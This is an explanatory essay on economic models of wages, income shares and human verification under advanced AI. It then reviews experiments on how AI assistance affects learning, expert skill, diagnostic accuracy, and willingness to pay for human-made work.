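In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay at their new, lower level. Korinek and Suh took the dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The model itself doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. A later overview of the scenarios, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), stresses that outcomes depend on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI advances.

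Faster automation can raise wage growth, up to a point. If there are always some tasks machines can't do, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages eventually collapse. At the best rate, wages would grow by 18% a year, about nine times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, so these figures are better read as an illustration of how wages depend on the pace of automation and investment than as policy targets.

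Korinek and Suh also consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in the baseline AGI scenario. It would start holding back automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost all of its potential output. Reserving certain jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, could also support wages if there were enough such jobs.

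In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. When they add a fixed resource, such as land, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Automated research has the opposite effect and raises wages. In Restrepo's extended model, machines also do scientific work, and the technology they discover raises the output of both people and compute. Wages therefore rise with technology, although output rises faster. For example, if compute grows by 30% a year and this improves technology by 10% a year, wages grow by 10% a year and output by about 40%, so workers become much richer while their share of income shrinks. In Korinek and Suh's version, automated research makes both wages and output infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. They expect fixed resources to limit the process eventually, but they don't combine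 the two effects in one model. Their work therefore doesn't settle whether productivity will grow quickly enough to offset the scarcity of land, on which Barnett's forecast depends.

Workers in different occupations may also face the change at different speeds. If compute is the main constraint, Restrepo expects that firms will automate a task only once enough compute is available to make it worthwhile, and that wages will adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as they have an algorithm that works. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way can see their wages drop suddenly, while those in jobs that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium for a time.

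Thompson and colleagues expect some occupations to follow each path. They cite a study's estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain economical for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because chip makers are approaching the limits of how small they can make components.

### Who owns the machines, and how far the models can be trusted

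Wages can collapse without making people poor. Korinek and Suh model a single representative household that owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so it can grow richer while its wage falls. Real households differ greatly in what they own. In the last row of the worked example, compute earns £198,000 and workers earn £2,000. A claim on about 1% of the income from compute would therefore double the workers' income, while anyone without one would have only their wage.

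Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government payments or charity even if their wages wouldn't feed them. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to decide how income is shared, and that workers might not receive even the value of what they produce. None of these models explains why the owners would agree to share.

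Economists can use these models to check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions will hold. Restrepo's model is a counterexample to the claim that wages must fall to zero once machines can do everything, and Barnett's is a counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living wage. Economists would need evidence from outside the models to determine whether compute will stay scarce, how much land matters and how fast AI will improve.

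Timing is a particular weakness of these models. Restrepo's result that the labour share goes to zero holds as compute grows without end, and has no date attached. Benzell put the chance of a very large fall in the labour share within a century of AGI at more than 90%, but the chance of the share dropping below 1% at less than 10%. He also put the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today at 70%, which he raised to 71% after going through Restrepo's argument.

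These models also leave out the time it takes to check machines' work, a problem that has already appeared in mathematics. In the office example, the 100 machines' letters and contracts go straight to the clients, and nobody has to check whether they are right.

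## Economic models in which human checking and knowledge stay scarce

A firm whose machines draft its contracts has to decide whether to pay somebody to check them. Suppose 5% of the drafts contain an error, each error costs the firm $10,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. A check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $400, so the firm should pay for it if it costs $100. If the machine improves until only 0.1% of drafts contain an error, the same check saves an average of $8. An error would then have to cost $125,000 to justify a $100 check, which is plausible in a hospital or a power station but not for most contracts.

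A second machine can have much the same effect. If it checks the drafts before the reviewer and catches 90% of the errors, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The reviewer then adds value only by catching errors the machine missed, and the check is worth $40. If those errors are hard for people too, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, the check is worth $10.

Some economists nevertheless expect human checking, judgement or knowledge to stay scarce and valuable. Their models differ on what machines will be unable to supply.

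### Cheap execution and costly verification

Restrepo concluded that nobody would miss human work in an economy with AGI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply that people will be missed, because somebody has to verify what the machines do. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as compute and the machine's stock of knowledge grow, so doubling compute halves it. The cost of verification depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long the outcome takes to become clear. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail, however much compute is available.

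An experienced person can often foresee the outcome, which makes checking faster, but experienced people also earn more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a novice but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

The dangerous tasks are those that machines can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone" because firms have a reason to use machines for them anyway: the firm keeps the savings, while much of the harm from undetected errors falls on others. Their measure of the problem, the "measurability gap", is the share of tasks that machines can do more cheaply than people minus the share that people can affordably verify. The gap can understate the risk because it ignores how far the two groups of tasks overlap. If machines can do 60% of tasks more cheaply and people can affordably verify 50%, the gap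 is 10 percentage points, but the zone could contain anywhere from 10% to 50% of all tasks.

In Restrepo's formula, people's work and machines' work add up. Catalini and colleagues instead multiply two kinds of labour:

*N*^(1−α) × *M*^α

*M* is measurable work, which people and machines can both do, though machine work counts only if somebody can verify it. *N* is the human work of steering and checking where no reliable measure exists, and it grows with time and experience. The exponent α is between 0 and 1. With this formula and competitive pay, the people who supply *N* receive a fixed share of national income. If they receive 30% today, they will still receive 30% after machines have increased *M* a hundredfold. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, labour's share would shrink towards zero.

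The authors chose this formula partly because it is easy to work with, so it can't show that human judgement will stay scarce. Their definition of *N* can't show this either, because it counts a check as part of *M* once a machine can measure whether something is right, as when a program passes an automatic test. Lean's check of a formal proof would therefore count as execution, and perhaps only reading the theorem's statement would remain in *N*. The definition leaves people whatever machines can't yet check, which could turn out to be very little.

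They argue against letting AI verify AI because the two systems may have learned from similar data and so share blind spots. In the contract example, a firm might believe that its second machine catches 90% of errors when it catches only 30%. The firm would then value a human check at $40 and drop it, although the check would still be worth $280. This risk is a good reason to test the two machines separately, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep the job, since firms can use systems that make different mistakes and human reviewers share blind spots too.

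### When one human task limits the rest

A shortage of verification could limit the whole economy if nothing else can make up for it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of "weak links", tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones hold back output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which means more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

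They assume that cognitive work makes up a third of US output and ask what would happen if machines did all of it with infinite productivity. Output would rise by a little under a fifth, because people would still have to do everything else at the old speed. The result is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5 output would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

In the long run, nearly everything depends on the last few tasks.

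| What machines eventually do | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| All but a human share that shrinks towards zero | Settles at about 36% | Speeds up |
| All but a fixed few per cent | Falls to zero | Slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers end up with all of the income if machines never take over the final few per cent of tasks, about 64% of it if the human share keeps shrinking without disappearing, and none if machines take over everything. Data from the next few decades might not show which outcome is coming, because when the model is fitted to the US private business sector, incomes follow almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, incomes in the model become infinite before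 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. The paper is a preliminary version, and its history of which tasks machines took over comes from asking ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the two camps' very different growth forecasts largely to how seriously they take weak links.

A weak link need not involve understanding what a machine has produced. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia during the night and rewiring a renovated building. If these were the last human tasks, care workers and electricians could become very well paid even if nobody checked proofs. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide what hypothesis to test, an example closer to the mathematicians' case.

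Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies similar reasoning to a single job. In its model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others.

For example, suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks and does each with a quality of 0.8 out of 1. The quality of the whole is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A machine that also achieves 0.8 then takes over two of the tasks. The worker now has four hours for each remaining task and raises their quality to 0.9, so the whole improves to about 0.52. The gain comes entirely from the worker's extra attention. If the machine takes a third task and the worker spends all eight hours on the last, raising its quality to 0.95, the whole falls back to about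 0.49. Whether a firm gains by automating one task therefore depends on which others it has automated.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans illustrates this research with a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on strategy. The better service may attract more clients, or the firm may employ fewer lawyers. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once the firm could plausibly automate the whole job, because the lawyer's remaining work may be more valuable than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to paying for it.

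People may lose even a task that they do better than the machine. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study production as a series of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. The cheapest arrangement may have the machine do a middle step that people do better. If a person would improve that step by $5, but interrupting the machine, explaining the work and handing it back would cost $8, the firm will leave the person out. A human check in the middle of a long automated process could disappear in this way even though people were still better at it.

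### Whether the remaining work needs more expertise

When machines take over some of a job's tasks, pay for the people who still do the job may rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on whether the removed tasks require more or less expertise than the remaining ones. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Removing the easy tasks leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, so wages rise and employment falls. Removing the hard tasks opens the job to more people, so wages fall and employment rises.

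Their example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average inflation-adjusted hourly wage rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

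Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations, which is much more convincing than two examples. They acknowledge that employment among accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and firms didn't need that much more accounting. Either way, clerks who kept their jobs gained, but those who lost them may not have.

On this theory, a job checking machines will pay well only if checking takes scarcer expertise than doing the work did. An engineer who has to find a subtle flaw in a machine's bridge design may need to know more than the engineers who used to draw such designs. A warehouse worker who confirms that a machine's label matches the box needs to know less than the clerk who once worked out the price. In mathematics, checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis took expert knowledge, but much less than finding the proof.

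It is also easy to misjudge how much work remains. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews within organisations, warns that a machine's success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much staff time the exceptions take. If a machine handles 90% of cases, but the other 10% used to take 40% of the staff's hours, it saves at most 60% of those hours.

### Where the next checkers come from

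People who review contracts well have usually drafted many themselves. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation threatens this source of expertise, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Their model multiplies formal education by practice to determine how much experience people gain, so someone with no practice gains no experience however long they study. If practice has an exponent of 0.7, a junior who gets a tenth of the usual practice gains about a fifth as much experience. Existing experience also fades, so the total stock shrinks unless new people keep learning.

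An individual firm may have little reason to prevent a shortage of experts. It saves money as soon as it stops hiring juniors, while the shortage appears years later and also affects its competitors. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a related model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work can reduce long-run growth because novices no longer learn from experts.

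Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice could replace the lost work, and that AI might train people better than traditional apprenticeships did. Their model weights each hour of simulation by how realistic it is. But somebody has to pay for the simulation, because trainees produce nothing to sell while they use it. Traditional juniors covered part of the cost of their training by doing useful work.

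The experts who remain face what the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". Each time they correct a machine, they create data that can train it to work without them. This counteracts the shortage of checkers. If experts retire faster than machines learn from their corrections, the remaining experts become more valuable and errors become more common. If the machines learn faster, firms may never need the checkers they failed to train.

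### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

Experts also rely on knowledge that other people have built up, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe how accurate AI advice could erode it. In their model, a good decision takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer tracks down a rare fault and posts the solution online. But they study to solve their own problem, and each person's contribution is too small to affect their decision to study.

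In this model, an AI system gives each person accurate advice about their own case. People make better decisions at first, but they study less and so leave less general knowledge to the next generation. That makes studying less rewarding, so the next generation studies even less.

General knowledge in the model is the precision of a shared estimate of something that keeps changing, as medicine and technology do. If *X* is the current stock, *S* is what people's studying adds and *D* is the uncertainty that change creates, the next generation's stock is

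1 / (1/(*X* + *S*) + *D*)

Suppose *X* and *S* are both 5 and *D* is 0.1. The next stock is 1/(0.1 + 0.1), so knowledge holds steady at 5. If AI advice halves what studying adds, to 2.5, the stock gradually falls to about 3.9. It falls further if people respond to the lower stock by studying even less, as they do in the model.

General knowledge can disappear altogether if people respond strongly enough to a lower reward from studying. The threshold is an elasticity of 4. When the reward falls by 10%, people with an elasticity of 1 study 10% less, while people with an elasticity of 5 study about 41% less. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if the AI is accurate enough, every society does, whatever its starting level. Below 4, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under fairly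 mild conditions, long-run welfare is highest when the AI's accuracy is limited.

According to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, nobody has measured the elasticity, so it is unknown whether it is above or below 4 in any real profession. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real grandparents, teachers and senior colleagues can pass on what they know and insist that younger people learn it.

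In the model, one remedy is to help people pool what they learn, which always raises welfare. The other is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate on purpose, if necessary blocking it completely until knowledge has recovered. The critique calls this second remedy politically infeasible. A patient, for example, would have to accept a worse diagnosis today so that future doctors would know more. AI might help with pooling, but Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve what people learn.

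The main version of the model assumes that AI doesn't produce general knowledge, which now looks weak in mathematics. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let machines add to the shared stock of knowledge, which can then no longer fall to zero. In their numerical example, a machine contribution of 2.5 would replace everything people had stopped contributing. They name formal proof checking as a field where this is realistic, because a program can confirm that a result is right. But the model doesn't distinguish between a theorem people understand and one they only know to be true, and when mathematicians received many of the proofs of 2026, they knew only that the results were true.

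### If machines are better at checking too

If people are no longer better than machines at any part of checking or judging, a human check can do more harm than good. In the contract example with an error rate of 0.1%, suppose the reviewer also mistakenly rejects 2% of the sound drafts, at a cost of $1,000 each. The check saves $8 per draft in errors caught but costs about $20 in false alarms, leaving the firm about $12 worse off. In the four-task example, if the machine's quality rises to 0.97, it achieves about 0.89 by doing all four tasks. Leaving one task to a person who gives it a full day and reaches 0.95 lowers the total to about 0.87.

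The models' predictions about pay change as well. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital then receives all the income. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, human judgement no longer has a separate role. Only measurable work remains, and the cost of machine time limits what it pays, as in Restrepo's model. Shared human knowledge could decline without reducing output, though people who value understanding for its own sake would still lose something.

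People might still be needed to judge whether an output is what somebody wanted and to take responsibility for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues include the first task in the work of directing machines, but the customer is often best placed to do it, and does it without pay, as shoppers do when they try on a shirt. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to earn money by guaranteeing machines' work. But a guarantor mainly needs enough capital to cover losses and a record of how often they occur, just as a car insurer can cover drivers without checking each journey.

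Checking can supply that record, a benefit the $8 figure leaves out because the calculation takes the 0.1% error rate as known. Suppose a firm produces 100,000 contracts a year and pays a reviewer $100 each to check a random 1,000. This costs $100,000, or $1 per contract produced. If the error rate is still 0.1%, the reviewer will find about one error. If it has risen unnoticed to 5%, the reviewer will find about forty, and the firm will learn that it is losing an average of $500 per contract. The sample is well worth its cost, but it requires only a hundredth as much checking as reviewing every contract. It also works only if the reviewer can still recognise an error. Otherwise the firm must rely on another machine or wait for the contracts to fail.

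## Experiments on learning, skill and checking with AI

Reviewers have to learn to recognise a machine's errors, and many people now learn their trade beside a machine that will supply the answers. Researchers have tested whether these people still gain understanding and, in other trials, whether someone who already understands the work improves on what the machine does alone. So far, people tend to learn less when they take answers from the machine and often learn more when they have it explain things. How much a competent person adds depends largely on whether the machine is already better at the task.

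### Learning from a machine that supplies the answers

The best-known trial, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers.

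The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
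|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students with textbooks, though they believed they had done better. The study's title was changed to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* when it appeared in a journal in 2025, which describes the results more fairly.

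GPT Base's users seem to have done badly in the exam more because they had copied its answers than because they had learned its mistakes. It gave the right answer to a practice problem only 51% of the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how users did on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors much easier to catch.

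Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the trial measured what they could do immediately after practising, not what they remembered a month later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper reports as 17%, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

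The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person would need to check a machine's code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing errors on their own. Within the AI group, quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
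|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

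Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, repeated the comparison using a newer model, GPT-5, in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

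Part of that difference came from the design. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group that could ask for the answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a separate test beforehand, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, and those who had not solved 77%. Most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no assistant. The answer and hint groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, which makes prior ability a less likely explanation.

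Participants in the first experiment also skipped more problems after losing the assistant, 20% compared with 11%. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the results may apply more to people with little reason to try than to a trainee whose career depends on the skill.

### Learning from a machine that explains

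A plain chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of them then immediately took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI while studying and writing scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Cheating on the test may account for about a fifth of that gain. A week later the lead was about 4 points, and the evidence for it was weaker.

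These students mostly used GPT-4o, the same model as Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who learned less with it. The instructions may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic, gave everyone the same amount of time and rewarded good results. The students who used AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. An employee with a deadline is probably more like the programmers than the students.

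How students used the chatbot mattered here too. About 9% of those who used it, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays far above those of students without AI, but they no longer had an advantage when they wrote again unaided a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up about seven or eight places.

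The largest trial of designs meant to protect learning had a somewhat bigger effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Two of its researchers had also worked on the Turkish trial. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including coaches that answered questions with questions, tutors that set practice problems and simulated business contacts for students to interview. Classes were randomly assigned to get their tools immediately or a term later.

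Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, or ten to thirteen places in a class of 100. The data are also consistent with almost no gain, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked. Instructors may also have taught with more energy because they had just built something for their students. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the result is best read as a comparison of teacher-planned AI with whatever students were already doing.

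Some of the teaching may not need a human teacher. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system that chose each student's next practice problem raised scores on a written exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with a fixed order of problems. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. Gains counted as equivalent if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. That margin is nearly as large as the effect Li and colleagues measured, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better. But the result supports the earlier suggestion that a machine might take over the teacher's part in a lesson on fractions.

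*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied students outside a trial, where they choose their own habits. It used millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study relied on existing differences in how easily a chatbot could answer a problem and whether anyone was supervising, so other changes could have affected the result. Still, it suggests that the bad habits seen in short experiments also occur outside them.

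### Whether experts lose skill

People who already have a skill may lose it if a machine does the work for them. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software.

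This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because something else that changed over those six months, such as the mix of patients or the season, could have caused the fall. Doctors may also have reserved the software for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, which would lower the detection rate in examinations without it even if their skill was unchanged.

A later Norwegian study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without the software, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 examinations. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at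 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the same three periods.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Their own study had no comparison group either, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Together, the two studies don't settle whether the software weakens doctors' skill.

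Experts may sometimes learn from AI as well. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. If this is common, experience helps people learn from AI, which would add to the economists' worry about where the next generation of experts will come from.

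### Whether a person improves the machine's result

A trial has to compare a person working with AI against the AI alone to show what the person adds. Many medical trials instead compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, which shows what the AI adds.

The largest of these is the Swedish mammography trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or screening in which software first sorted the images by risk. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. As the medical reference service Epocrates notes, the radiologists with AI had less reading to do, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

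The remaining cancers were diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that may be due to chance. Together with the detection figures, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening, rather than appearing before it. Because of this, the trial is much stronger evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers than that it prevents cancers from appearing between screenings.

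The Swedish trial did not test AI alone, so its results don't show whether the software would have done worse, as well or better without a radiologist.

Other studies include the missing comparison. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a continually updated analysis of experiments on people working with AI, and its latest run covers 420 papers. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, since a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on its own patients.

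The project updates a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, most of which used older systems that sort cases into categories. The most useful result of the 2024 analysis, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that people and machines together did better than either alone when the people were better than the machine, but when the machine was better, adding people made the results worse.

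A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a physician overrules it for ten of them. If the physician chose those ten at random, they would spoil about nine correct diagnoses and could fix about one wrong one. To help, the physician must correct more diagnoses than they spoil, which requires knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong. Even a physician who is very good at diagnosis may not know this.

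People can also fail by not correcting the machine's mistakes, as the Turkish students did with its arithmetic errors. They scored 42% on practice problems with GPT Base, which was right 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers. The two figures use different scales, but there is no sign in them that the students improved on the machine's answers.

In medicine, the results depend on the task. A 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that giving physicians a chatbot made little difference to their reasoning, while the chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it. The physicians apparently didn't make full use of the chatbot's good advice. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses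 of complex cases.

Newer results are also mixed. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, according to Medical Economics, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. With a gap that wide, a physician would have few opportunities to help. But Dermatology Times reports that in a 2026 skin cancer study, experienced dermatologists were still the most accurate on unusual growths. MedPage Today (2026) describes a trial of rheumatology cases in which physicians using a diagnostic model were faster but no more accurate than those without it.

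Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues went further in a medical journal in August 2026. Epocrates reports that they thought AI alone would probably soon provide better care on five basic mental tasks of medicine than physicians who supervise it, and that they called this prospect "unsettling". This is a forecast by experts who reviewed the evidence, not a trial result. Physicians would still perform physical procedures, and someone would still have to be responsible for mistakes.

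### What short trials can say about later systems

Most of these experiments were brief, and all used models that developers have since improved on. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* cites a survey in which 31 of 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less, typically with about 36 students in each group. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Becoming a good radiologist or programmer takes years, and a small loss in one session might grow over that time or disappear once the person noticed it.

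Copying answers will probably still harm learning as models improve, because the harm doesn't depend on the machine being wrong. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions, and people still learned less. A better model gives the learner even less reason to struggle with the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students using versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT, although the later version reasons better. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with systems that carry out whole programming tasks, since the programmer then doesn't have to decide what to ask.

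Better models could also teach better, so the gains from explanation may grow. If he asks for more than the answer, this is fairly encouraging for a mathematician like Litt, who would happily learn a machine's proof.

Results on people and machines working together are likely to go out of date sooner. If a person helps only when they know something the machine doesn't, they can help in fewer cases as the machine improves. A 2024 trial that found a benefit from human review is therefore weak evidence that the same review helps today. A finding that the machine did better alone than with a person's help is more likely to hold up, at least for similar tasks.

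None of these trials shows whether keeping a skill enables someone to supervise a machine that is much better at the task. The programmers who avoided AI were better at debugging, but Shen and Tamkin tested them on quiz questions, not on faults that an advanced system had failed to find in its own code. If the programmers couldn't find those faults, their understanding would do little to make the software safer.

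Learning is also hard to measure on the scale at which people now use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with the machine's help. Trials can show what people can do without it, but only for small groups.

Testing a policy instead of a particular model can keep a trial from becoming obsolete. Li and colleagues let instructors revise their AI tools over three semesters, so their result is about giving teachers control of AI and could hold even after all the models they used are gone. However, they observed few classes for a second or third semester, so they don't yet know whether the gains last.

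## Experiments on whether people value human involvement for its own sake

A tutor or designer who no longer improves on the machine's work could still earn a living if customers wanted a person involved. The human premium is the extra amount someone will pay because a person made a product, when the product is no better. Experiments have produced different estimates of its size. People readily say they value human work more, but they don't always pay more for it.

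### What buyers pay for

Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. The descriptions differed in how much AI had been involved and whether a print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and AI-generated prints by 21%. He attributes the difference to people regarding anything a machine made as reproducible, however few copies exist.

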